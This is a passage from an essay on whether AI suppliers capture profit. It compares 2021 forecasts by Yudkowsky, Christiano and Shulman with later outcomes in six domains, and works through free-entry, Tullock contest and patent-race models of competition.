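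A few months' lead over open models can decide whether a closed model repays its training cost. Suppose a closed model costs $1 billion to train and sells for a year. It earns $200 million a month above its running costs until an open model matches it, and $20 million a month afterwards. With a four-month lead, it earns $960 million and loses $40 million. With a seven-month lead, it earns $1.5 billion and makes a $500 million profit. These numbers are invented, but both leads are within the range that researchers have measured.

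### The chip supplier

Companies need chips whether they run open or closed models. NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8 per cent. Its net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of revenue.

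Nvidia fits Teece's account well. Advanced chips are hard to copy, and many programmers have written software specifically for Nvidia's. When AI developers compete harder with one another, they may even buy more chips.

Nvidia's profits do not show that its customers' AI products will be profitable. Nvidia gets paid when companies buy chips for their data centres, which can be years before those companies earn the money back. Some of Nvidia's income therefore comes from investors who are betting on AI rather than from people who use it. If those investors lose confidence, Nvidia's sales could fall even while more people use AI.

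Nvidia also depends on scarce assets that other companies own. It has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia said the increase came mainly from multi-year contracts for memory chips, so memory makers may be gaining bargaining power. Nvidia's gross margin is likely to stay very high, though Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects it to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the following quarter.

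### Whether AI developers can keep their margins

A closed model is partly protected from copying. Teece describes petrochemical companies that license a process but keep the catalyst secret. Analysing the catalyst doesn't reveal how to make it, so licensees have to keep buying it. Similarly, a closed model's customers see its answers but not its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The model's protection is weaker than the catalyst's, because rivals can train their own models on its answers.

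The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are some of the best evidence that a developer can improve its margins despite a short lead. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.01 a year earlier (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Its operating margin improved from −184 per cent to about −4 per cent, or to 10 per cent on the company's own adjusted measure (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026). The $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) came mostly from a non-cash accounting charge. Open-weight models were only about four months behind for much of this period.

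It is harder to tell why customers paid. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. Large companies may want a supplier they trust with their data, and may not want to rebuild their software around another model. Trust and service similarly helped General Electric compete against EMI. Anthropic's existing customers also spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, but this mostly reflects how quickly they were adopting AI, and doesn't show that they would stay if a rival offered something better.

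The third quarter of 2026 was a partial test. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in three months, much slower than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks one likely reason was that its models had become less impressive compared with those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions that demand may be seasonal. If he is right about the models, customers were paying largely for better models than rivals offered, and Anthropic has to keep spending on research to keep them. Its adjusted operating margin was still 11 per cent that quarter, so any loss of its lead had not yet forced it to give up profit.

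Products built for a single domain may be better protected than general models if they collect data that nobody else has or become part of how a customer works. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, emphasise that protection from copying and ownership of specialised assets work together. A start-up with unique invoice data may still have to share its profit if another company controls the accounting software.

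### What to watch for

The most useful sign of whether a supplier will keep the money is how customers respond when an equally good rival charges less. If they renew without a discount, the supplier probably has something the rival cannot copy. The supplier probably lacks that advantage if customers use software that sends each task to the cheapest model. Gross margins are more informative than prices because they show whether costs are falling as fast as prices. A forecaster can also measure how long rivals take to match each new product, preferably using private tests that developers cannot prepare for.

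Contracts help to identify scarce assets. When buyers pay years in advance for memory chips, or give up a share of their revenue to connect to an accounting package, the chipmaker or the software company is well placed to take the profit. It is a bad sign for independent suppliers when the company that controls distribution starts to include a similar feature for free.

These signs can change a forecast a lot. In the earlier invented example, the chance that suppliers capture enough value was 0.4 and the chance of profit was 0.168. Suppose that customers renew at full price despite an equal rival in 60 per cent of domains where suppliers capture enough value, and in 20 per cent of the others. Seeing such renewals in a domain raises its chance of capture to 0.67 and its chance of profit to 0.28. Suppose instead that a free built-in version appears in 10 per cent of domains with capture and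 50 per cent of those without. Seeing one lowers the chance of capture to 0.12 and the chance of profit to 0.05. Nobody has measured these percentages for AI domains.

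## Six AI domains, what was expected of them and what happened

In September 2021 several people who study the future of AI argued in online chats about how quickly it would become useful. The main participants were Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Their wider dispute was whether progress would come smoothly or in jumps, but they also made forecasts about driving, translation, companion chatbots and coding. We can now compare those forecasts with what happened. We also include radiology and voice assistants, because other people made confident forecasts about both.

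The participants disagreed most about which industries would be open to AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky thought that regulation held back aircraft, medicine and housing more than a shortage of clever ideas did, so better AI would change little there. Christiano answered that there was still plenty of room for AI to make a difference in factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips.

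*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* continued the argument. Carl Shulman, who has long studied the economics of advanced AI, looked for large US industries that AI could enter under existing law. He listed driving and warehouses, worth hundreds of billions of dollars each, as well as sales and software. Software was worth close to half a trillion dollars, and he called its development "almost wholly unregulated". Yudkowsky replied that Shulman had listed encouraging factors without accounting for how much could go wrong.

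### Self-driving cars

Companies have often promised driverless taxis years too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the carmaker would have more than a million of them on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In October 2021 General Motors told investors that Cruise, its driverless taxi company, could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

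In a discussion of the language model GPT-3 with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations, and called such a car "economically almost worthless". If the car needs a driver for the other 1 per cent, the taxi company has to pay that driver for the whole trip and saves nothing. Without a driver, a few failures can cost more than all the successful trips earn.

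Some simple arithmetic shows when this argument applies. Let p be the chance that a system does a task correctly, g the gain when it does, and L the loss when it doesn't. Using the system is worthwhile if

p × g > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (g + L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless trip saves $10 in wages and a failed trip costs $10,000 on average. The car then has to complete more than 99.9 per cent of its trips to save money. At 99 per cent, it loses about $90 a trip. If each trip contains 50 independent situations, a car that handles 99 per cent of situations completes only about 60 per cent of its trips.

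If a coding tool saves a programmer $10 when its suggestion is right and wastes $2 of reading time when it is wrong, it has to be right only 17 per cent of the time to break even. The loss is small because the programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does any harm, which a passenger in a driverless car usually can't do with a bad turn. Bad code that the programmer misses would raise the loss, but a coding tool can still be worth buying at a level of accuracy that would be too low for a driverless car.

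Yudkowsky allowed one exception. If people could still build new cities, he said, they could fence off the roads and admit only self-driving cars that can handle 99 per cent of situations. The cars would work there because the situations they can't handle would never arise. He doubted that anyone would be allowed to do this.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers only in areas it has mapped and tested, a less drastic approach than building a new city for driverless cars. Staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, and 15 million rides in 2025.

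Regulation was a smaller obstacle than Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because governments would be slow to approve one. But California let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had already been hit by another car, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. This fits better with Shulman's view that regulators were keen to allow cars about as safe as human drivers. In early 2026 ordinary buyers still could not buy a car that drives itself everywhere without supervision, so Yudkowsky may yet be right about the delay. But Tesla still told its customers to watch the road, which suggests that the technology's limits caused the delay at least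 as much as the law did.

Waymo had raised about $27 billion from investors by February 2026, including $16 billion that month. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's revenue or profit separately. Assuming an average fare of $20, 400,000 rides a week would bring in about $0.4 billion a year. Alphabet's "Other Bets", a group of businesses that includes Waymo, lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.6 billion.

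The failed programmes make the domain's record much worse. Apple reportedly spent over $10 billion on a car project it cancelled in 2024. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Including Cruise, the total is more than $22 billion. If driverless taxis earned a profit of $5 a ride (an invented figure), earning that back would take over 200 years at 400,000 rides a week, or about eight and a half years at ten million. Neither calculation includes Waymo's own spending.

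### Machine translation

Yudkowsky told Shulman that he would pick "universal translators that finally work" as a place where AI's economic effect might rise above trend. He admitted that he had expected the same in 2019, after OpenAI released GPT-2, and that it had not happened. Shulman put the translation industry at tens of billions of dollars a year. He thought that working translators would create hundreds of billions in annual value, for instance by making it easier to send work abroad.

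Later in 2021 Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow more like twofold a year than tenfold. Five doublings would take it to $3.2 billion in 2026. Yudkowsky answered that the number of users could jump, but that it was much less clear whether anyone could keep competitors out and charge high prices.

Yudkowsky's answer has held up well. Machine translation is now good enough for most everyday purposes. Google said in 2025 that people were translating about a trillion words a month with its products. At 10 cents a word, a plausible price for a human translator, that would cost $100 billion a month, which nobody would pay. Google charges businesses $20 per million characters for standard translation. At that price, and at six characters a word, a trillion words would bring in about $120 million a month. But most people translate for free,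 so Google collects much less than that directly.

Specialist companies do charge for translation. DeepL, a German company that sells translation software to businesses, raised $300 million in May 2024 at a valuation of $2 billion. That is at most about a tenth of the annual sales of the translation industry, whose work its software can do. DeepL competes with Google's free service and with general chatbots, which translate well although translation was not their main purpose.

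Christiano's forecast is hard to score because he forecast value, not revenue, and nobody records how much of companies' spending on general chatbots is for translation. His $3.2 billion figure could be too high or far too low.

The wider economic benefit is also uncertain. Yudkowsky thought that translation might spread widely and still do little for trade or migration, since language is only one of the barriers. Software engineers, for example, would still need visas to work abroad. He put the chance of a large effect on labour mobility below a half, and the spread of free translation since then has not obviously proved him wrong.

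### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

US hospitals instead offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists that year, about 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

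This defence has some merit. US regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, and some of them match specialists at spotting a particular problem, such as bleeding in the brain. But a hospital that wants to replace a radiologist needs software that can spot nearly everything, including rare conditions with few examples to learn from. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose which scans to do and take legal responsibility for the result.

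Even very good software may not reduce the number of radiologists. Suppose they spend 40 per cent of their time reading images and AI halves that time. Each patient then takes 80 per cent as much of their time as before, so each radiologist can handle 25 per cent more patients. If doctors order 25 per cent more scans because they are cheaper and faster, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

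Shulman's 2021 forecast was better. He expected that in licensed professions such as healthcare, a licensed person would pass on the machine's advice and so serve more people. He was probably too optimistic about how mechanically they would pass it on. If we apply the formula for the 99 per cent car to radiology, a radiologist who checks every scan reduces the loss from a mistake, but also the gain, because the hospital still pays for the checking.

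Profits have disappointed investors so far. IBM paid $1 billion in 2015 for Merge Healthcare, a medical imaging company, partly to train its Watson AI to read scans. In 2022 it agreed to sell Merge and most of its other health data businesses. Heartflow, which uses AI to analyse scans of the heart's arteries, had revenue of about $126 million in 2024 and lost about $96 million. Heartflow is one of the more successful companies in the field, so other suppliers are probably not doing much better.

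### Voice assistants

In 2018 OC&C Strategy Consultants predicted that Americans' spending through voice assistants would rise from $2 billion a year to $40 billion by 2022. The idea was that people would order whatever they had run out of by talking to a speaker in the kitchen. Amazon had the most to gain because it owned both the leading assistant, Alexa, and an online shop.

Amazon had sold more than 500 million Alexa devices by 2023, but people mostly used them to play music, set timers and ask about the weather. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in 2018 that only about 2 per cent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year. Shopping by voice is awkward because it's hard to compare ten kinds of detergent by listening to a list.

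Amazon sold many of its Alexa devices at or below cost and hoped to earn the money back later. The division that makes them lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2024. That figure also covers Kindle readers and other products, so Alexa's own losses are uncertain.

Amazon's managers justified continuing by crediting each device with some of the money its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon. This can be sensible, because a free feature might bring in customers, but it can also hide a loss. If a household already spends $1,000 a year at Amazon, buys a speaker and then spends $1,020, the speaker has added at most the profit on $20. A manager who credits it with the profit on all $1,020 will greatly overestimate its success.

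Alexa's number of users was a misleading predictor of profit, because when a company loses money on each device and earns little afterwards, more users mean larger losses. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version built on a large language model. It costs $19.99 a month but is free for members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service. Alexa+ converses much better than the old Alexa, so it may remove the technical obstacle. The free offer to Prime members suggests that Amazon is still unsure how many people would pay for it separately.

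### Companion chatbots

Yudkowsky was more excited than the others about chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. In the September 2021 chats, he said that if he bet on a sudden jump in income at all, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding tools or companion chatbots. He imagined that companions might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry in ten years. Shulman called the example silly because Hollywood and video games are far bigger than the market Yudkowsky had in mind, and big technology companies had larger uses for AI than either.

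Later that year Yudkowsky and Christiano compared companions with self-driving cars. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if companions passed $1 billion a year in revenue before self-driving cars passed $10 billion. He expected that social attitudes would have to change before the companion business could grow, and that they might change at very different speeds in different countries. Yudkowsky's impression was that companions would reach $1 billion before AI could drive freely on ordinary roads. But he worried that some restricted kind of self-driving might find a lightly regulated niche and reach $10 billion first.

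By early 2026 neither business had clearly reached its threshold. Driverless taxis would need about 9.6 million rides a week at $20 each to bring in $10 billion a year, and Waymo was providing 0.4 million. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, estimated that companion apps would take in a little over $120 million in 2025. To reach $100 billion by 2031, that figure would have to roughly triple every year.

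Yudkowsky had also wondered whether companions were already earning more than $1 billion in China. That seems unlikely, because Talkie is one of the most popular companion apps, and the Chinese company that runs it, MiniMax, had revenue of only about $30 million from all its products in 2024.

App-store figures leave out websites and general chatbots. *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love the Bots* points to decisions by xAI, Meta and OpenAI to open their chatbots to erotica. Its author, Zoltkowski, founded JanitorAI, one of the largest romantic chat companies, so he has an interest in making the business sound important. But if people use a general chatbot as a companion, part of their subscription arguably counts. Suppose general chatbots earn $20 billion a year from subscriptions. If 1 per cent of that is for companionship, it adds $200 million, and the total is still far below Christiano's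 threshold. If 5 per cent is, the total has already passed $1 billion. Neither man said in 2021 how to count this revenue.

The technology worked well enough for millions of people to spend hours talking to companions, but it was hard to get them to pay. Many users are young and can talk to a chatbot for free. Every long conversation also costs the supplier money, unlike an extra hour of a video game that runs on the player's own computer. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the technology of Character.AI, a leading companion company, and hire its founders. The founders were well-known AI researchers, so the price reflects the demand for their skills more than the profits from companionship.

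### Coding

Christiano gave the clearest numerical forecast in the chats, for Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code and had come out a month earlier. He guessed that its value would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. He thought the first version was not yet useful, but that each year's improvement would make it somewhat more useful. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

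If coding tools had earned $10 million in 2021 and their revenue had doubled every year, they would earn $320 million in 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code, its coding tool, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had about $2 billion. Their combined revenue was about 14 times the forecast $320 million, without counting GitHub Copilot, the Microsoft product that grew out of Codex. Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, which at its basic price of $10 a month would add more than $500 million a year.

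Christiano was therefore right that revenue would compound from a small start, but he greatly underestimated the rate. Revenue grew about fourfold a year, from $10 million in September 2021 to $4.5 billion in February 2026. However, his forecast was about Codex, not all coding tools, and OpenAI withdrew the original Codex model in 2023, so the forecast looks either too high or much too low, depending on what counts as Codex.

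Whether the growth was smooth also depends on what one measures. Claude Code's growth looks like a jump, since it reached a run rate of $1 billion about six months after its general release in May 2025, while revenue across the whole domain rose more gradually because programmers had been paying for Copilot since 2022. Yudkowsky proposed a bet that Christiano would win if income from Codex followed a smooth exponential curve and Yudkowsky would win if it was "jumpier". They never agreed how to measure that, and each could probably claim to have won.

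Shulman's reasoning worked best for coding. Programmers could use the tools without a regulator's approval and test the results by running the code. But low regulation alone would not have singled out coding, because Shulman also described warehouses as lightly regulated and said robotics software was the limit there. Yudkowsky had a different doubt about warehouses, which was that a tenfold drop in Amazon's warehouse costs would not by itself let it ship ten times as much. Shulman replied that Amazon still had a lot of market share to take.

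Yudkowsky also doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he admitted that he could more easily be wrong about this. His doubt makes sense when only direct savings are counted. Software was worth about $500 billion in an American economy of about $23 trillion, so if AI cut the cost of producing it by 90 per cent, the saving would be $450 billion, or about 2 per cent of output. The effect could be much larger if cheaper software led people to automate work that nobody bothers to automate now.

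A domain can be very profitable without adding much to world output. If suppliers kept a tenth of that $450 billion, they would earn $45 billion a year. An investor in coding tools could agree with Yudkowsky about the economy and still expect large profits.

The profits are less certain than the revenue. Microsoft reportedly lost an average of more than $20 a month on each Copilot user in early 2023, when most paid $10. Computing has become cheaper since then, but the tools now do far more work per request. Cursor has to pay for models from companies such as Anthropic, which sell competing coding tools. Anthropic as a whole was close to breaking even in the first half of 2026, but its published margins do not show what it earns from coding alone.

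When Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to agree on a bet about Codex, Yudkowsky warned that if several companies competed, they might earn much less than the value they produced, and that better technology might not change this. Customers have shown that they will pay for coding tools, but it is not yet clear how much of the money suppliers will keep.

### The results side by side

The table uses the latest figures given above. The revenue figures are not comparable with one another because some are run rates, some are estimates and some cover a single company.

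| Domain | Forecast | Money committed | Revenue or profit | Which steps held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GM, 2021: Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030 | Over $22 billion on three failed programmes; about $27 billion raised by Waymo | Waymo: roughly $0.4 billion a year in early 2026; profit unpublished | Capability in limited areas; adoption small; capture unknown |
| Translation | Christiano, 2021: $0.1 billion a year, roughly doubling | $0.3 billion for DeepL in 2024 | Mostly free to users | Capability and adoption held; capture mostly failed |
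| Radiology | Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists in five to ten years | $1 billion by IBM for Merge | Heartflow: $126 million revenue, $96 million loss in 2024 | Capability partial; adoption as an aid; capture weak |
| Voice assistants | OC&C, 2018: $40 billion of US shopping by 2022 | Device losses in the next column | Amazon devices: over $25 billion lost, 2017–2021 | Free use held; paid use failed |
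| Companions | Yudkowsky, 2021: perhaps $100 billion by 2031 | About $2.7 billion in Google's deal with Character.AI | Apps: about $0.12 billion revenue in 2025 | Capability and free use held; few people pay |
| Coding | Christiano, 2021: below $10 million a year, then doubling | Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 | Two products: $4.5 billion run rate in early 2026; profit unclear | Capability and adoption held; capture undecided |

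None of the six domains has clearly become profitable for its suppliers as a group, though coding has by far the best chance of doing so soon. In three of the others (translation, voice assistants and companions), huge numbers of people use the products but few pay for them. A forecaster who invested in these three only because they expected people to use the products would have been right about usage but lost money.

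It is also hard to predict how much profit equipment suppliers will make from AI. In September 2021 Christiano guessed that Nvidia's AI chips sold for ten times what they cost to make. He expected competitors such as Google to erode this markup, and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had made the same bet with his own money over the previous year and lost, because his shares in other chip companies rose 50 per cent while Nvidia's rose 70 per cent. Nvidia's gross margin then rose from about 65 per cent in the year to January 2022 to about 75 per cent in the year to January 2025. Christiano had correctly expected spending on AI to grow enormously, but was wrong about which company would profit most from it.

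### How much six cases can show

These six domains are not a random sample. They were chosen with hindsight, and they are well known because they succeeded, failed expensively or caused controversy. A list made in 2016 might have included legal research, farming robots, fraud detection and tutoring. Including fraud detection could have made the record look better, because banks had been paying for it for years without much publicity.

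Choosing which forecasts to quote causes a similar problem, because the 2021 chats contain dozens of remarks about the future and it is easy to pick the ones that turned out well or badly. Yudkowsky's remark that suppliers might be unable to charge much for translation now looks perceptive, but he attached no probability to it. He often described what could happen under his view without saying what was likely. Christiano gave more numbers, which makes it easier to show that he was wrong, but it would be unfair to conclude from this that he is the worse forecaster.

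Many of the outcomes could also change. Yudkowsky's forecast of a hundred-billion-dollar companion industry runs to 2031, and GM's forecast for Cruise ran to 2030, although Cruise no longer operates taxis. Waymo might become very profitable if it can expand cheaply to many more cities. Coding tools might turn out like translation if free models become good enough for most programmers.

Six cases would be too few to estimate how often AI domains become profitable, even if the cases were random and their outcomes were final. If 39 per cent of all AI domains eventually became profitable, a random sample of six would still contain no successes about one time in 20. With one success in six, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.4 to 64 per cent. Ten successes in 60 would give an interval of about 8 to 29 per cent, narrow enough to be useful to an investor.

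A fair test would therefore start with a complete list from a fixed date, such as every use of AI that received venture capital in 2016. Researchers would draw perhaps 60 domains from it at random and define the boundaries of each before looking at the results. They would also need forecasts recorded at the time, with probabilities and dates. If no such forecasts exist for 2016, researchers could collect some now for a new list and wait ten years.

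They would also have to follow every company that entered each domain, including those that closed, and add up what all of them spent and earned. This is the hardest part because private companies rarely publish accounts and large companies combine many products in a single figure. Alphabet could disclose whether Waymo makes money on each ride, but nobody outside the company can work it out from the published accounts.

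## How a large prize attracts investors and competitors

None of the six domains has clearly repaid its suppliers, yet investors keep funding them. This may be reasonable, because a large enough prize can justify an investment that will probably lose money, and investors can often learn a lot before they spend most of the money.

### Paying for a trial first

Staged investment means paying for a small trial first, with the right but no duty to pay for the full project later. Suppose, with invented numbers in millions of dollars, that a trial costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.1. If it succeeds, building the product costs 100 and returns 400. A company that commits everything at once spends 110 and gets back 0.1 × 400 = 40 on average, so it expects to lose 70. A company that waits for the result builds only after a success, and expects

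−10 + 0.1 × (400 − 100) = 20

The difference of 90 is the building cost that the second company avoids nine times out of ten.

Now suppose that success is half as likely but pays 800. The average return is still 40, so committing everything at once still loses 70. But staging gains −10 + 0.05 × (800 − 100) = 25, because the company pays the building cost half as often. Uncertainty can therefore attract money, since when two projects have the same average return, the one with the rarer and larger success is worth more to an investor who can stop early. The gain in this example can't exceed 30, the average return minus the cost of the trial, however rare the success.

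The trial also has to be informative. If it passes every product that will succeed but also 30 per cent of those that will fail, the company in the first example builds 37 per cent of the time and loses 7 on average. Many AI demonstrations are like this, because they test whether the technology works but not whether customers will pay for it.

Staging helps much less when the trial is most of the cost. If the trial costs 60 and building costs 50, the total is still 110, but the staged investor loses 25. Driverless cars are close to this case, since a company has to develop the car and test it for years before it learns whether a taxi service makes money. General Motors could stop funding Cruise's taxis at any time, but it had spent more than $10 billion before it did.

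Microsoft's investment in OpenAI went much better. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019, when OpenAI had no important product to sell, and reportedly committed another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent was worth roughly $135 billion. This is one investor's paper gain, and the case is famous because it went well, so it is weak evidence of how staged bets on AI usually turn out.

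### Entry until the profit is gone

Other companies can see the same opportunity. Under free entry, they keep joining until the expected profit of one more entrant is zero. Let V be the prize, q the chance that the domain works at all, and c the cost of entering. If n companies enter and each is equally likely to take the whole prize, each wins with probability q/n and expects a profit of

qV/n − c

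Each company's expected profit reaches zero when the number of companies, n, equals qV/c. For example, if the prize V is $100 billion, the chance q that one of the companies wins it is 0.2, and the cost of entry c is $1 billion, 20 companies enter. Each pays $1 billion for a 1 per cent chance of winning $100 billion, so its expected profit is zero.

There is an 80 per cent chance that the domain doesn't work and all 20 companies lose their money. Otherwise one wins and 19 lose. On average 99 per cent of the entrants fail, even though each made a fair bet. A high failure rate therefore doesn't prove that investors were foolish. *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022) cites research on US manufacturing in which 61.5 per cent of new plants had closed after five years and 79.6 per cent after ten. Rational companies could fail much more often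 than that if the prize were large enough.

If the prize doubles to $200 billion, 40 companies enter and each one's chance of winning halves to 0.5 per cent. Together, the companies always spend nc = qV, which is the average value of the prize. Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for this loss of a prize's value through competition. The chance that the domain is profitable for its suppliers as a group stays at 20 per cent when the prize grows, and only the sums they win or lose get larger.

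The calculation assumes that everyone knows q. If they all believe it is 0.2 when it is really 0.1, 20 companies still enter, but together they lose $10 billion on average.

It also assumes that anyone with $1 billion can join. If only five companies can get enough chips and skilled researchers, each has a 4 per cent chance of winning and an expected profit of $3 billion. A forecaster should therefore ask what keeps other companies out and for how long.

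Another assumption is that all the companies succeed or fail with the same technology. Suppose instead that each tries a different approach with an independent 2 per cent chance of working, and that one of the successful companies, picked at random, takes the prize. Companies then keep entering until there are 80, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 80 per cent. Some of the extra spending is useful, because more attempts make success more likely. But from the 36th company on, each new entrant adds less than $1 billion to the expected prize, and the rest of its expected gain comes at the other companies' expense.

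Several companies can also win, as Claude Code and Cursor may both do in coding. Splitting a fixed prize between two winners wouldn't change the number of entrants, because each would have twice the chance of winning half as much. But two winners may compete on price and shrink the prize. If that cuts the prize from $100 billion to $40 billion, only eight entrants can break even on average. If 20 have already entered because they expected a single winner, they lose an average of $3 billion each.

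### Choosing how much to spend

In the free-entry example, every company pays the same amount. In reality a company can often improve its chances by spending more than its rivals. A standard model of this is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. A company that spends x against rivals who together spend y wins with probability x/(x + y), so it expects

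V × x/(x + y) − x

One more dollar of spending raises the company's expected prize by V × y/(x + y)². The company keeps spending until that gain falls to one dollar. If n equal companies all do the same, each spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend (n − 1)V/n.

For a prize of $100 billion, two rivals spend $25 billion each, five spend $16 billion each, and 20 spend $4.75 billion each. Their combined spending rises from $50 billion to $80 billion to $95 billion, so many rivals together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. Doubling the prize doubles what every rival spends. If the domain may not work at all, the expected prize, qV, replaces V.

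Each rival's expected profit is V/n². If joining the contest costs an extra F, companies join until that profit equals F, which gives n = √(V/F). Suppose the prize is worth $20 billion on average and joining costs $0.2 billion. Ten companies join, and each spends $1.8 billion on top of the joining cost. If the prize quadruples, the number of companies only doubles to 20, whereas it would have quadrupled in the free-entry example. Each company's spending rises to $3.8 billion. The Tullock version seems closer to the development of general AI models, where a few companies have very large budgets.

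The model fits lobbying better than research, because the rivals' spending determines who gets the prize but has no effect on what the prize is. In the model, two companies that spent $1 each would have an even chance at $100 billion, even though neither could develop a driverless car on that budget.

### Patent races

Economists who model patent races assume that spending more brings an invention sooner. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each company pays a lump sum at the start, and a larger sum gives it a higher chance of success in any given year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. In their reply, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed only the payment schedule, so that each company pays every year until one wins.

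Let h be a company's own yearly rate of success, a its rivals' combined rate, r the rate at which it discounts future money, and V the value of the prize on the day of the invention. The company's expected profit is

Vh/(a + h + r) − x

in Loury's model, where x is the lump sum. In Lee and Wilde's it is

(Vh − x)/(a + h + r) − F

where x is yearly spending and F is a fixed cost of taking part.

Replacing the fixed sum with a yearly budget reverses the predicted effect of a new rival. In Loury's model, each company spends less when a rival enters, because it is less likely to win but must still pay the full sum. In Lee and Wilde's, each company spends more per year, because it expects the race to end sooner and so expects to pay the higher budget for fewer years.

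The table shows the solutions to both models for an invented case. A company's annual success rate is 0.05 times the square root of its spending in billions of dollars, so spending $4 billion gives a rate of 0.1, or one success every ten years on average. The discount rate is 10 per cent.

| Rivals and prize | Loury: each company's lump sum | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: each company's yearly spending | Lee and Wilde: average wait |
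|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 companies, $100bn | $11.9bn | 2.9 years | $4.0bn | 5.0 years |
| 5 companies, $100bn | $7.2bn | 1.5 years | $5.1bn | 1.8 years |
| 5 companies, $200bn | $14.8bn | 1.0 years | $20.2bn | 0.9 years |

A larger prize raises spending in both models. In Loury's model, doubling the prize doubles the lump sum but shortens the wait by only about 30 per cent, because each extra dollar shortens it less than the one before. In Lee and Wilde's model, doubling the prize roughly quadruples yearly spending. The race also ends about twice as fast, so each company's average total only doubles, from $9 billion to $18 billion.

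Loury concluded that, for a given number of companies, each spends more than is best for society because it ignores how its success hurts its rivals' chances. This conclusion assumes that the winner's profit is the invention's whole value. If customers receive most of the benefit, as Nordhaus estimated for the US economy, companies may spend less than is best for society.

Both models assume that somebody will eventually succeed, which is a poor assumption for a domain that may never work. They also assume that a company that has worked on the problem for five years has the same chance of succeeding as one that started yesterday with the same budget. But AI developers can build on their earlier models, data and customers, so a company that has fallen behind may do better to drop out. The first developer to succeed often has no patent to keep the others out, so when open models catch up within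 months, its prize is mostly a few months of higher prices.

### Whether people enter too often

All these models assume that companies judge their chances correctly. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether people do this. In each of 24 rounds, each participant had $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight entrants. The best-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranking was random in half the rounds and based on scores on puzzles or a quiz about sports and current events in the rest. Nobody learned their rank until the end.

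Each entrant beyond the market's capacity costs the group $10, so the group's total profit reaches zero when five too many people enter. The average total per round was $16.87 when ranks were random and −$1.56 when they depended on skill, so nearly two more people entered when they were betting on their own ability. The difference was larger in the four of the eight sessions whose volunteers had known in advance that skill would matter. Those groups made an average of $13.96 a round with random ranks and lost an average of $13.13 with skill-based ones. The volunteers seem to have forgotten that the others had also signed up because they thought they were good at quizzes.

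Camerer and Lovallo also asked participants to predict how many would enter, and the predictions implied that the average entrant would lose money. People entered because they thought they were better than average, not simply because they underestimated the number of competitors.

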